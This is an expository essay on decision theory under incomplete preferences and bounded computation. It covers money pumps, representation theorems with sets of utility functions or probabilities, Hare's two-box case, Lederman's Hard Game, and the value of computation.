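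The gaps could also close quickly. Suppose the woman considers legal and musical careers at ten salaries each and has a gap between every legal career and every musical one, which makes 100 gaps. If she turns down the best-paid legal career for a musical one, the rule forbids the other nine legal careers, so her behaviour has closed 90 of the 100 gaps. But the gap between the best-paid legal career and the best-paid musical one can't close in this way, because no option is better than either.

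Petersen proves a more general result of this kind for agents that don't know which options will appear later. However many choices such an agent makes, its behaviour will always leave some options unranked. For agents that do know which options may appear, he argues that the worry comes from confusing what the agent chose with what it had to choose. If a hungry and thirsty mule can't compare hay with water and sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have set off towards the water.

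This answers the claim that the agent's preferences have changed. It helps less with a worry about the agent's behaviour alone, since the mule still goes to the hay. But an agent with a gap between A and B can still behave differently from one with complete preferences. It may refuse to pay anything to make B more likely than A, and may still refuse after B has improved slightly. An agent with complete preferences can't refuse both times if the improvement is worth more than the payment.

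### From dominated strategies to expected utility

People who write about advanced AI often argue that it will maximise expected utility because it won't pursue dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. The argument relies on theorems that supposedly show an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it maximises expected utility.

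Thornley finds that none of the theorems these writers cite establishes this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Savage's theorem connect axioms with utility, but don't concern dominated strategies. The complete class theorem concerns dominated strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Dutch book arguments show that certain beliefs expose an agent to bets that guarantee a loss, but they don't constrain its preferences.

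That leaves money pumps, which require assumptions about how the agent chooses. Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all rely on completeness, so they fail if his argument for completeness fails. But his argument against cycles of strict preference doesn't rely on completeness, so an agent that keeps its gaps still has a reason to avoid such cycles.

Wentworth and David Lorell give another argument from dominated strategies to expected utility. They argue that advanced agents with gaps will tend to make commitments that complete their preferences. Their example is again John and David, who share a pizza and can each veto a swap. John likes anchovy least of the three toppings, so he vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy. David likes anchovy best, so he vetoes a swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Together, these vetoes stop them from getting from mushroom to pepperoni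 by way of anchovy, although both prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

They could agree in advance to give up these two vetoes. But if they can often swap anchovy for pepperoni and can rarely swap mushroom for anchovy, David may lose more than he gains. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by making the agreement partly random.

Suppose that in 100 meals, John and David start with mushroom 40 times and anchovy 60 times. When they start with mushroom, someone offers them anchovy, and when they start with anchovy, someone offers them pepperoni. They get only one offer per meal.

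| Agreement | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| Both give up their vetoes | 0 | 40 | 60 |
| John gives up his veto, David gives up his with probability 2/3 | 0 | 60 | 40 |

The last row gives the expected numbers. Both people prefer the random agreement to keeping both vetoes, because it replaces 40 mushroom pizzas with 40 pepperoni pizzas and leaves the number of anchovy pizzas unchanged.

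Wentworth and Lorell generalise from this example, arguing that an agent can gain by a random commitment of this kind whenever it prefers one option to another and has no preference between a third option and either of them. Once no such set of three options remains, we can group the options that the agent treats alike and rank the groups, which gives a utility function. They present this as a sketch and acknowledge that it may not work if John and David disagree about which offers are likely. The argument also yields only a ranking of outcomes. To show that the agent maximises expected utility, they would still need a reason for it to satisfy independence.

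Thornley objects that this argument relies on only one way to choose with incomplete preferences, a myopic veto rule. Under that rule, John and David judge each swap on its own and reject it if either of them dislikes the result. If they followed the Caprice Rule and saw that pepperoni would be available after anchovy, they would make both swaps without any agreement. If they didn't see this, they wouldn't know they had missed anything, so missing it would give them no reason to change their preferences.

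The argument therefore needs someone or something with foresight to choose preferences for an agent without it. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a designer, evolution or a training process might do this. Their argument is strongest when bounded people do it for themselves. For example, someone may have time on Sunday to decide how she will trade off rent against commuting, but no time to plan ahead when an estate agent calls on Tuesday.

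Even then, a commitment helps only if some offers are more likely than others. Thornley imagines an agent with a gap between A and B. Half the time, choosing B would later let it get A+, and the other half, choosing A would later let it get B+. If it chooses A with probability p, it misses the better option with probability 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is always 0.5. If the first case happens 60% of the time and the second 40%, committing to B reduces the probability of missing out to 0.4. But the agent will then never choose A, and it may have no view about whether that is an improvement.

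Wentworth replies that agents in such examples never actively prefer to keep their gaps, and Thornley accepts that this is a problem for him. An agent with a gap between A and B has no obvious reason to resist acquiring a preference for A, since it will never regard choosing A as worse than choosing B. So Thornley has a good reply to the claim that agents must complete their preferences, but he doesn't yet have a reason to expect their gaps to last.

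### When is more precision worth its cost?

Whether a bounded agent should close a gap depends partly on how often the gap will matter. Let ℓ be the amount by which closing it reduces the expected loss per decision, N the number of decisions, and K the cost of closing it. It is worth closing if

N × ℓ > K.

The agent that rounds job values to the nearest 10 loses an average of $167 in annual pay when it tosses a coin between two tied jobs. If job values are spread evenly over 100 points, two jobs tie a tenth of the time, so the expected loss is $16.67 per decision. Halving the width of the rounding bands makes ties half as common and halves the average loss from each, so the expected loss falls to a quarter, or $4.17. Suppose each halving has a one-time cost of $1,000.

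| Width of bands | Saving per decision | Decisions needed to recover $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| From 10 points to 5 | $12.50 | 80 |
| From 5 points to 2.5 | $3.13 | 320 |
| From 2.5 points to 1.25 | $0.78 | 1,280 |

Someone who will choose between jobs only five times in her life shouldn't halve the bands at all, while an employment agency that makes 500 such comparisons should halve them only twice. Since each halving saves a quarter as much as the one before, an agent will eventually do better to leave the remaining ties alone, unless the effort each halving takes falls just as fast. So the commenter in the earlier exchange about finite precision was right that finer preferences might not be worth the effort.

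The calculation is different if the agent's values don't settle the weights. Tossing a coin between law and music then has no expected loss, because neither career is better by the woman's own standards. She loses only if a series of choices leads her to something worse than she could have had. Suppose such an agent tosses a coin at each swap, and one decision in a thousand starts a pump with $1,000 at stake. It loses the $1,000 in a quarter of the pumps, which averages 25 cents per decision, or $2,500 over 10,000 decisions.

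If settling the weights costs $3,000, it isn't worth doing for this reason alone. But if remembering refused options costs 5 cents per decision, the agent can avoid the whole loss for $500. Settling the weights would become cheaper only after 60,000 decisions. So even when money pumps are common enough to worry about, completing one's preferences may not be the best protection against them.

These calculations assume that the agent knows roughly how much it stands to lose. Finding that out also takes computation, which is a problem for any theory of when to stop thinking.

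### Is the loss irrational?

Gustafsson would say that such calculations are irrelevant to his argument, because he isn't trying to show that acyclic preferences are useful. He holds that if preferences would force an agent to break a requirement of rationality in even one possible situation, they are irrational in every situation, because whether someone is rational shouldn't depend on luck. So to him it doesn't matter whether the agent will ever meet an exploiter.

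Gustafsson's main premise is that it is irrational to knowingly pay for something one could have kept for free. This is hard to deny, but it applies less clearly to a bounded agent. If the agent could have kept the option only by making further comparisons, and the time and effort they required would have been worth more to it than what it lost, it could not have kept the option for free. His examples avoid this problem because the agents in them can reason through every future offer without spending time or effort.

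Gustafsson also distinguishes paying for something one could have kept from missing a gain. Suppose someone makes an endless series of offers, each for more money, but anyone who accepts them all must return the money and pay a penalty. Even an agent with ordinary preferences has to stop somewhere and miss a larger sum. Gustafsson concludes that missing a sure gain is not by itself a sign of irrationality. By that standard, John and David's vetoes don't show that they are irrational, since they never end up with a pizza that either likes less than the one they started with. But they have much less of an excuse than someone facing an endless series, because they have only two swaps to consider.

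Andreou (2024), in *Preferences, Proxies, and Rationality*, defends some gaps and cycles without appealing to the effort of thinking. People often use a subjective response as a proxy for something harder to judge, and such proxies can lead to gaps or cycles. She argues that even an ideally rational agent may care about the proxy itself instead of what it stands for. If so, gaps and cycles are not always irrational, and a money pump may show only that an agent shouldn't naively follow disorderly preferences.

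This seems right for someone who cares about the proxy itself. The candidate in the dean's office might care about both rank and salary in a way that no fixed score captures. But if she was only using a quick rule to find the post that would suit her best, the cycle shows that at least one of her comparisons was wrong. She could avoid the cycle by scoring each post once and keeping the scores, which would take no more judgements than comparing the three pairs.

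Limited computation also becomes a weaker excuse as the losses mount. The candidate might reasonably not think the trade through the first time she pays the dean $60. By the tenth round she has lost $600, and she only needs to remember the earlier rounds to see what is happening.

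## Can expected-utility theory do without completeness?

Suppose that the woman choosing between law and music has a real gap in her preferences. She knows the facts and has thought about both lives for years, but her values still don't settle how much weight to give security. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't apply to her because it assumes completeness. Economists have developed a theory that does apply, by dropping completeness and keeping the other axioms.

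In a 1962 passage quoted in Lederman's *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023), Aumann questions completeness by asking whether rationality demands that a person make definite comparisons between all possible lotteries, even over a few basic outcomes. Three careers give infinitely many lotteries, one for each way of dividing the probability among them. Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, add that people can perform only finitely many computations in a lifetime, so no one could satisfy a theory that requires keeping infinitely many preferences coherent.

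Gustafsson's comparison with a calculator rebuts the argument from finite minds, because someone who has a utility for each of the three careers can rank any two lotteries over them with a little arithmetic. But the woman doesn't have those utilities to begin with.

### A set of utility functions

If one utility function can't represent her preferences, several may. Let U be a set of utility functions, and let E(u, x) be the expected utility of x according to u. Then

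x ≽ y if and only if E(u, x) ≥ E(u, y) for every u in U.

She strictly prefers x to y if x scores at least as high as y on every function and higher on at least one. If x scores higher on some functions and y scores higher on others, she has a preference gap between them.

Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved in 2004 that preferences over lotteries have this form if they satisfy transitivity, independence and a continuity condition. Their theorem also restricts the set of outcomes, but any finite set qualifies.

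Two utility functions are enough to represent the preferences of the woman, whose weight on security lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The first, u₁, uses a weight of 0.4, and the second, u₂, uses 0.6. Both use the same scores for law and music as before, and a raise adds 0.1 to law.

| Career | u₁ | u₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 5.4 | 6.6 |
| Law with the raise | 5.5 | 6.7 |
| Music | 6.6 | 5.4 |

Both functions give the raise a higher value, but they still rank law and music differently, so the preference gap remains. Including weights between 0.4 and 0.6 doesn't change the resulting preferences, because the value they give an option is an average of its values on u₁ and u₂.

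The other axioms still hold. Transitivity holds because if every function ranks x at least as high as y and y at least as high as z, every function ranks x at least as high as z. Independence holds because mixing x and y with the same third option, at the same odds, changes both expected utilities in the same way, so each function's ranking of the two stays the same.

This theory requires the woman to settle less than the standard one does, but she has to evaluate each career twice to compare them. Someone with more conflicting values might need a dozen utility functions. Replacing one utility function with a set of them therefore doesn't save a bounded agent any effort.

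### A set of probabilities

Truman Bewley developed a similar theory for agents whose gaps come from their beliefs. His agent has one utility function but a set C of probability distributions over the possible states of the world. For options f and g whose outcomes depend on the state,

f ≽ g if and only if Σ p(s)u(f(s)) ≥ Σ p(s)u(g(s)) for every p in C,

where each sum runs over all states s.

For example, a tenant can have either $50 or a ticket that pays $100 if a new railway line opens next year. She values money linearly and thinks the chance of the line opening is somewhere between 40% and 60%. The ticket is worth $40 at one end of this range and $60 at the other, so she has a gap between the ticket and the $50, and would still have one if the sum were $51. Unlike the woman with open weights, she could close her gap by learning more about the railway.

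Bewley's rule requires a preference to hold under every probability in the tenant's set. We could instead say that she weakly prefers one option to another if at least one probability in her set makes it at least as good. Ehud Lehrer and Roee Teper call such preferences justifiable. The tenant then weakly prefers the ticket to the $50, because the ticket could be worth $60, and the $50 to the ticket, because the ticket could be worth only $40. So she is indifferent between them. She is also indifferent between the ticket and $51, although she prefers $51 to $50.

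Her preferences are now complete, but they violate PI-transitivity. The agent that rounds job values faced the same choice when it had to interpret its ties.

Nakamura and Yanagita (2025), in *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity*, study the preferences that lie between these extremes. They imagine a decision maker with several selves, which we can think of as advisers, each with a set of probabilities. There are two natural ways to combine the advisers' views on whether f is at least as good as g.

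- Firm support: at least one adviser finds f at least as good on all of that adviser's probabilities.
- Broad support: every adviser finds f at least as good on at least one of their own probabilities.

Nakamura and Yanagita prove that, within this family, preferences are complete exactly when we can represent them by a rule that accepts either kind of support. To see why such a rule makes preferences complete, suppose f lacks firm support against g. Then every adviser has some probability on which g is better, so g has broad support against f. The agent therefore always has a preference in at least one direction.

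They also consider a weak form of transitivity. If the agent weakly prefers a sure sum x to an uncertain option f, and f to a sure sum y, then it must weakly prefer x to y. The tenant violates this condition if she follows the "at least one probability" rule. She weakly prefers $45 to the ticket and the ticket to $55, but she doesn't weakly prefer $45 to $55. The condition corresponds to a rule that requires both kinds of support. An agent whose preferences are complete and satisfy this condition behaves as if it averaged the margins by which f wins or loses under the two procedures.

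So reaching verdicts easily helps an agent satisfy completeness but makes transitivity harder to satisfy. These theorems describe procedures that would produce the preferences in question. Like von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, they are not evidence that anyone reasons this way.

### Prospects that are too complex to evaluate

Bewley's tenant lacks evidence, but an agent can also have gaps in its preferences because it cannot combine everything it knows. In *Subjective Complexity Under Uncertainty*, Valenzuela-Stookey (2020) says that an agent understands an uncertain prospect well if it regards some sure outcome as exactly as good. He derives a limit N from assumptions about when such an outcome exists. The agent understands a prospect well if and only if the prospect has at most N different values, ignoring events with no chance of happening.

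The agent can only place a more complex prospect between simpler ones. The lower bound is the best simple prospect whose outcome is no better than the complex prospect's in any state. The upper bound is the worst simple prospect whose outcome is at least as good as the complex prospect's in every state. The agent weakly prefers f to g if f's outcome is at least as good as g's in every state, or if the lower bound of f is at least as good as the upper bound of g.

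Suppose that a prospect yields 0, 10, 20 or 30 units of utility in four equally likely states, and that N is 2. A simple prospect that yields 0 in the two worst states and 20 in the two best never yields more than the original, so its expected utility of 10 is a lower bound on the original's. One that yields 10 in the two worst and 30 in the two best never yields less, so its expected utility of 20 is an upper bound. No other prospects with two values give tighter bounds.

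| Values the agent can handle (N) | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 20 |
| 3 | 12.5 | 17.5 |
| 4 | 15 | 15 |

If N is 2, the agent has a gap between this prospect and a sure 14. If we add 1 to every payoff, the agent prefers the improved prospect to the original because it is better in every state. But the bounds rise only to 11 and 21, so the agent still has a gap between the improved prospect and the sure 14, which means that complexity alone has produced the small-improvement pattern.

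Unlike the theories of Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok and of Bewley, this theory does not keep the independence axiom in full. Suppose the same agent compares a sure 4 with a prospect that pays 10 in the first two states and 0 in the others. The prospect is worth 5, so the agent prefers it. We now replace each option with a coin flip between that option and the complex prospect above. Across the four states, the coin flip that replaces the prospect has average values of 5, 10, 10 and 15, and the one that replaces the sure 4 has average values of 2, 7, 12 and 17. Neither is better in every state, and both have more than two values, so the agent can only bound them. The first has a lower bound of 8.75, which is below the second's upper bound of 12, so the agent no longer has a preference. Independence requires it to prefer the first.

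Valenzuela-Stookey requires independence only when the agent understands all the options well, including the mixtures. This seems right for a bounded agent, because mixing two options can make them harder to compare without changing what the agent cares about.

He keeps transitivity but acknowledges a drawback. If the agent knows a sure equivalent for each of two simple prospects, transitivity requires it to be able to compare them. Suppose one is a bet on rain and the other a bet on a train strike. An agent that compares them by looking at the difference in every state has to consider four combinations of rain and strike, even though each bet has only two results. It might therefore be able to value each bet separately but not compare them, which would violate transitivity. The model fits agents that score options one at a time better than agents that compare them state by state.

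There is a correct way to fill the gaps in the agent's preferences. The agent has a probability for every event and a utility for every outcome, and together these make the four-state prospect worth exactly 15. Valenzuela-Stookey suggests that an agent that has to choose without knowing this might cautiously use the lower bound or recklessly use the upper one. With N at 2, the cautious agent would take a sure 11 over the prospect, and the reckless one would take the prospect over a sure 19. Judged by its own probabilities and utilities, each would lose 4 units on average.

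### A dollar in one of two boxes

Gaps in preference that would remain however much the agent calculated raise a harder question about risk. The philosopher Caspar Hare illustrated it with two opaque boxes, in a case that works like the two-envelope case. A coin toss decides which box gets the law contract and which gets the music contract, and the woman sees only that the right-hand box also gets a dollar.

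| | Law is on the right | Music is on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Right box | Law and $1 | Music and $1 |
| Left box | Music | Law |

She could choose by comparing the boxes' prospects. A box's prospect is the list of things it might contain, with their probabilities. Both boxes offer an even chance of law or music, and the right one also contains a dollar. Every utility function in her set gives the right box a higher expected utility, so on this approach she must take it.

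Hare developed this view into a theory called prospectism. It permits an option if and only if that option has the highest expected utility on at least one coherent completion of the agent's preferences.

She could also reason one state at a time. However the coin landed, she has no preference between the contents of the two boxes. So she knows that if she could look inside, she would be free to take either. On this reasoning, being unable to look doesn't oblige her to take the right-hand box.

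Bales and colleagues think she doesn't have to. They defend a principle they call Competitiveness, which permits an action if, in every state, its outcome is no worse than that of any alternative. (They consider only cases where the agent's choice doesn't affect how likely the states are.) Both boxes meet this condition, so the principle permits her to choose either one.

Hare had argued by analogy that the woman must take the box with the dollar. Suppose there is only one box, which contains law or music depending on a coin toss, and she can take it with or without an extra dollar. She must obviously take the dollar. Her options give her the same chances of the same outcomes as in the two-box case, so if those chances determine what she may choose, she must take the right-hand box there too. Bales and colleagues reply that she must take the dollar in the one-box case because refusing it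 would make her worse off however the coin lands, whereas taking the left box in the two-box case would not make her worse off either way.

They support this reply by replacing the coin with a die that puts law on the right if it lands on six and music on the right otherwise. Prospectism now permits her to take either box, but it still requires her to take the dollar in a version with one box and a die. They find this mismatch surprising. It seems less so given that the right box now probably holds music and the left box law. She has a gap between the careers, so we should expect her to have one between these boxes too. With a fair coin, the boxes offered the same chance of each career, and only the dollar distinguished them.

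Hare also argued that the dollar is a reason for the chooser to take the right box and that she has no reason to take the left one. To answer this, Bales and colleagues describe someone who has lost everything in a fire. A charity tosses a coin to decide which of two boxes gets a voucher for a suit shop and which gets a voucher for a casual clothes shop. It adds a dollar to the right box. If the coin landed heads, it also adds a suit to each box.

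| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Right box | Suit-shop voucher, suit, $1 | Casual voucher, $1 |
| Left box | Casual voucher, suit | Suit-shop voucher |

He very much wants the casual voucher together with a suit, and only the left box might contain both. But counting his reasons item by item favours the right box, because the two boxes are equally likely to contain each voucher and equally likely to contain a suit, and the right box also contains a dollar. That is the wrong choice, so we should count reasons by complete outcomes instead.

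This is a good answer to Hare's argument about reasons, but it doesn't answer the argument from prospects, which is already about complete outcomes. The left box gives this man an even chance of the combination he wants and the right box gives him no chance of it, so reasoning by prospects can also favour the left box.

Competitiveness also depends on a detail that seems irrelevant. Suppose two separate coins decide what goes in the woman's two boxes, so that both might contain law. Each box has the same chance of containing law as before. But the left box is now worse in the half of the states where both boxes contain the same career, so it is no longer competitive. A stronger principle that Bales and colleagues find plausible would require her to take the right box. It is hard to see why she may ignore the dollar if one coin decides the contents of both boxes but not if two coins do.

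### Mira's game

Someone who accepts the dollar still faces another problem. *Of marbles and matchsticks* (Lederman 2024) describes a collector called Mira, who always wants more marbles and more matchsticks, values each extra one as much as the last, and neither seeks nor avoids risk for its own sake. But her preferences have a gap between keeping what she has and trading two marbles for four matchsticks, and another between keeping what she has and trading two matchsticks for four marbles.

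Someone offers to toss a coin and make one of these two trades, depending on how it lands. Lederman calls this the Hard Game. On average, Mira would gain one marble and one matchstick, which she would gladly accept as a gift. But she will get only one of the two trades, and she prefers neither to what she has.

Lederman shows that three plausible principles conflict over this game.

- Unidimensional Expectations: if the prizes in a gamble differ only in marbles, or only in matchsticks, Mira is indifferent between the gamble and its average prize.
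- Independence: mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, at the same odds, doesn't change how she ranks them.
- Negative Dominance: if she prefers gamble F to gamble G, she prefers at least one prize in F to at least one prize in G.

To see the conflict, write (4, −2) for gaining four matchsticks and losing two marbles.

1. A coin flip that wins or loses four matchsticks averages zero, so Mira is indifferent between it and keeping what she has. The same goes for a coin flip that wins or loses four marbles.
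2. By independence, she is also indifferent between keeping what she has and rolling a four-sided die for (4, 0), (−4, 0), (0, 4) or (0, −4).
3. Now improve two of the prizes by adding four marbles to (−4, 0) and four matchsticks to (0, −4). The die gives (4, 0), (−4, 4), (0, 4) or (4, −4). Mira prefers this to the old die, and so to keeping what she has.
4. The prizes (−4, 4) and (0, 4) have the same number of marbles, so an even chance of them is exactly as good as (−2, 4). In the same way, an even chance of (4, 0) and (4, −4) is exactly as good as (4, −2).
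5. By independence, the improved die is therefore exactly as good as an even chance of (−2, 4) and (4, −2), which is the Hard Game.

So Mira must prefer the Hard Game to what she has, although she prefers neither of its prizes. This breaks Negative Dominance.

The same thing happens to the woman choosing a career. Suppose she could also teach, and teaching scores 5.5 for both security and satisfaction. Teaching is then worth 5.5 on both of her utility functions. This puts it between law and music on each function, so she has a gap between teaching and either of them. But a coin flip between law and music is worth 6 on both functions, so she must prefer the coin flip to teaching, even though she prefers neither law nor music to teaching.

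### What a defender of gaps must give up

Someone who thinks Mira's preferences are rational has to reject at least one of the three principles. Unidimensional Expectations is the least promising one to reject, because it comes close to describing someone who values each extra unit of a good equally and doesn't mind risk, and such a person is surely possible. Lederman also proves that the conflict remains if Mira dislikes risk or gets less from each extra marble, provided she can find a sure equivalent for every gamble over one good and can balance a better and a worse amount of that good against an amount in between.

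If we keep independence, we keep the set of utility functions and give up Negative Dominance. But then we have to explain why Mira should want to play. She doesn't enjoy tossing coins, and she doesn't prefer any of the prizes to what she has. Her preference for playing must depend on a feature of the whole game that none of its prizes has, and Lederman finds it surprising that rationality would require this.

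He suggests that perhaps one of the trades really is better for Mira than what she has, but it is indeterminate which. The game could then be determinately better for her even though neither trade is. This fits the career example if the woman's weights are vague. At every weight from 0.4 to 0.6, at least one of law and music beats teaching, and so does a coin flip between them. But someone like Raz, who holds that there is no truth about how such options rank, can't use this explanation.

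Giving up independence lets Mira decline the Hard Game. Lederman proves that Negative Dominance is consistent with a fairly strong theory with two main principles. Under the first, Mira should value a gamble at its average if she can rank all of its prizes against each other. She can rank the prizes of a coin flip that wins four of each good or loses two of each, so she should accept it, although it has the same average as the Hard Game. The second principle, stochastic dominance, requires her to prefer a gamble that gives her better chances across the board. It also requires the woman in Hare's case to take the dollar, so someone can hold that she must take the dollar and still refuse the Hard Game.

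This theory also doesn't explain why independence fails. Economists often reject independence because people are averse to risk, but they usually treat risk aversion as optional. A defender of Negative Dominance has to explain why independence fails even for Mira, who is risk-neutral. Lederman also reports that he could not find a simple formula for the theory. This matters for a bounded agent, which would at least know what to calculate if it had a set of utility functions.

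One could keep all three principles by insisting on completeness. Lederman thinks that his puzzle makes completeness somewhat more credible, but not much. Suppose Mira knows that neither trade is better for her than what she has, worse, or equally good, and that nothing else is at stake. She could reasonably ask why she should form a preference anyway. Besides, a ranking of gambles may have problems that don't cast doubt on the ranking of their prizes. People disagree about what a casino bet is worth, but nobody concludes from this that they can't compare amounts of money.

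Mira's case is also a problem for Competitiveness. Compare a gamble that loses four matchsticks on heads and wins four on tails with one that loses two marbles on heads and wins four on tails. On heads, the marble gamble leaves her with four more matchsticks and two fewer marbles than the matchstick gamble would, which is one of the trades she has no view about. On tails, it leaves her with four more marbles and four fewer matchsticks, which is worse than the other trade she has no view about, so she doesn't prefer the marble gamble's result there either. Competitiveness therefore permits her to choose the matchstick gamble. But that gamble averages zero, whereas the marble gamble averages a gain of one marble. If she values each gamble at its average, she must prefer the marble one. Lederman considers this a strong argument against any principle of this kind, because each gamble involves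 only one good and Mira can easily value each good separately.

Hare's own theory for the state-by-state view, deferentialism, has stranger results because it lets an agent use a different utility function in each state. Suppose Mira may give the two goods any positive weights, and someone offers her a coin flip in which she wins 100 matchsticks or loses one. She may give matchsticks almost no weight in the state where she wins and almost all the weight in the state where she loses. Deferentialism then permits her to refuse, although only matchsticks are at stake.

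### Choosing when nothing is best

When an agent's preferences have gaps, there may be no option that is at least as good as all the others. Bales and colleagues describe how Amartya Sen dealt with this problem in ethics. He distinguished optimising, which means choosing something at least as good as every alternative, from maximising, which means choosing something that no alternative beats. The woman can't optimise, but she can maximise by taking any career that isn't worse than any other.

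Other rules narrow the choice. Isaac Levi proposed that an agent may choose an option only if it is best on at least one of her functions. A cautious agent could instead choose the option whose lowest value across the functions is highest. Applied to Bewley's preferences, this rule is called maxmin expected utility. Under it, the tenant should take a sure $41 over the railway ticket because the ticket might be worth only $40. Bewley suggested a rule of inertia, under which an agent keeps what she has unless she strictly prefers something else.

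These rules give the woman very different advice about law, music and teaching.

| Rule | What she may choose |
|---|---|
| Anything not worse than another option | Law, music or teaching |
| Only what is best on some function | Law or music |
| The highest worst value | Teaching |
| Inertia | Whatever she already has |

Levi's rule excludes teaching because at every weight either law or music is better than it, although neither is better at every weight. Lederman objects to this kind of result. If the person choosing may teach when the only alternative is law, and also when it is music, why may she not teach when both are available?

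Someone who accepts independence can answer that the agent would rather toss a coin between law and music than teach. As long as she has a coin, teaching is worse than another of her options, so even the most permissive rule excludes it. Someone who keeps Negative Dominance can reject this answer, because on that view the agent need not prefer the coin toss.

Critics commonly complain that the permissive rule permits too much. In a series of choices, it leaves the woman open to a money pump unless she adds something like the Caprice Rule. Even in a single choice, it lets her take an option that only one function favors. Suppose a very large raise adds 1.19 to law. At a weight of 0.4, law still trails music by 0.01, but at 0.6 it leads by 2.39. She may still choose music, just as she could when the careers were evenly matched. If law then improves by another 0.02, she must choose law. It seems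 odd that this tiny improvement changes what she may choose when the large raise did not.

The problem is worse if the set of functions is wide. An agent that isn't sure which weights or probabilities to exclude may include some extreme ones to be safe, and each one it adds can only remove strict preferences. With enough of them, the agent may be left with no guidance except to avoid options that are worse in every respect.

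The woman could avoid the sudden change by using the middle weight, 0.5, and choosing law as soon as it is ahead at that weight. But this amounts to adopting a completion that her values don't favour over any other. A defender of the permissive rule can say that it permits so many choices because her values don't decide between them, and that a stricter rule would have to rely on something other than her values.

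## How can a planner with limited computation use expected utility?

Suppose an agent has a single utility function that covers every trade-off. Finding the best option may still take more computation than the agent has. Lecture notes on decision theory give a simple example. Someone offers you £100 for naming the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. You could easily say "181 and 457", and the answer follows from facts you already know. An ideal expected-utility maximiser would win the money, but most people would run out of time.

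### A standard and a procedure

We can use expected utility as a standard for judging choices or as a procedure for making them. The standard specifies which option an agent should take, given its beliefs and values, but not how the agent should find it. For example, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer pointed out that a fielder can get to where a ball will land without calculating the spot, by running so that the angle of her gaze to the ball stays within a certain range.

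Calculating expected utilities can itself fail to maximize expected utility. The same lecture notes describe an agent that can turn left, turn right, or sit down to calculate the expected utility of each turn and then take the better one. If calculating lowers utility at all, taking the better turn immediately has a higher expected utility. But the agent can use this advice only if it can already tell from its beliefs which turn is better. Otherwise, sitting down to calculate may be its best option.

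A good procedure can lead to a bad choice. Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, describes a satisficer who books the first hotel room that costs less than $150, is within five miles of her conference, has at least three stars and includes breakfast. She rejects an excellent $100 room because it is six miles away, and ends up in a barely satisfactory one near the top of her price range. Herbert Simon would have called her booking procedurally rational, because she decided in an appropriate way. Thorstad thinks we should judge the booking and the rule separately. The booking was irrational if another room had a higher expected utility, but the rule was still rational if no other way of deciding had a higher expected utility after counting the effort of using it.

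Thorstad supports this with a well-known puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. They may have good reason not to check, because checking every easy-looking sum would waste time. But once they see the mistake, they don't defend the answer.

### What is a computation worth?

An agent that can stop and think has to decide whether more thought would pay. According to *Static and Dynamic Values of Computation in MCTS* (2020), Ronald Howard was the first to work out mathematically what a piece of information is worth, and Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald later extended the idea to computations. A computation is valuable because it might change what the agent does. If the agent will act straight after computation c, then

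value of c = (expected value of the best option after c) − (expected value of the best option now) − (cost of c).

Suppose option A is worth $100. The agent thinks option B is equally likely to be worth $90 or $106, and a computation would reveal which. B has an expected value of $98, so the agent would take A if it had to choose now. After the computation, it would take A if B turned out to be worth $90 and B if it was worth $106. On average it would get $103 instead of $100, so the computation is worth $3 before subtracting its cost.

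If A were worth one cent more, the agent would get $103.005 on average after the computation and $100.01 without it, so the computation would still be worth $2.995. Larger changes in A's value affect the computation's value as follows.

| Value of A | Best expected value now | Average after computing | Gain before cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $90 | $98 | $98 | $0 |
| $94 | $98 | $100 | $2 |
| $98 | $98 | $102 | $4 |
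| $102 | $102 | $104 | $2 |
| $106 | $106 | $106 | $0 |

If the computation costs $2, the agent should perform it whenever A is worth more than $94 and less than $102. So A's value can rise by almost $8 within this range, and the agent should still deliberate.

With A at $100, the agent ranks everything it can do: computing is worth $101 after its cost, A is worth $100 and B is worth $98. An observer who saw it take neither A nor B, before and after such an improvement, might mistakenly conclude that it had a preferential gap. If the agent couldn't compute, one cent would be enough to break a tie between A and B. We could test the woman choosing between law and music similarly, by asking which career she would take if she had to decide at once. If a $1,000 raise still made no difference, the value of further thought couldn't explain her hesitation.

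The formula above assumes that the agent will stop after one computation. *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) calls the result the myopic value of computation and contrasts it with the full value, which assumes that the agent will continue optimally. The two values can differ. Suppose A is still worth $100, and B is worth $80 plus two unknown parts, each equally likely to be worth $0 or $12. Checking only one part can't change the agent's choice, because even if that part is worth $12, B's expected value rises only to $98. So the myopic value of checking either part is zero before subtracting the cost of the check. But if both parts are worth $12, B is worth $104. An agent that checks the second part only when the first is worth $12 will gain $4 a quarter of the time, or $1 on average. If each check costs 40 cents, it will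 spend 60 cents on average, so it should start checking, although a myopic agent wouldn't.

*Learning to select computations* (2017) describes the full theory, in which the agent stops computing when no computation has a positive value, and then takes the option that looks best.

However, B's value may follow from things the agent already knows, just as the factors of 82,717 follow from the rules of arithmetic. Standard probability theory would then require the agent to be certain of that value, so an agent that gives it a probability of 50% breaks the rules. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes a warning that such time-limited estimates "cannot obey the standard axioms of probability and utility theory". A bounded planner can still use the expected utility formula, but the theorems that justify maximising expected utility don't show that such a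 planner should.

### Deciding how much to think

Working out the value of a computation also takes computation. Thorstad illustrates the resulting regress with someone deciding how much to save for retirement. She could pick a sum at once or first use a method to work it out. But there are several methods, so she might first think about which to use, and before that about how to choose between them. If each step has to be optimal, she seems to need an answer at every level before she can save anything.

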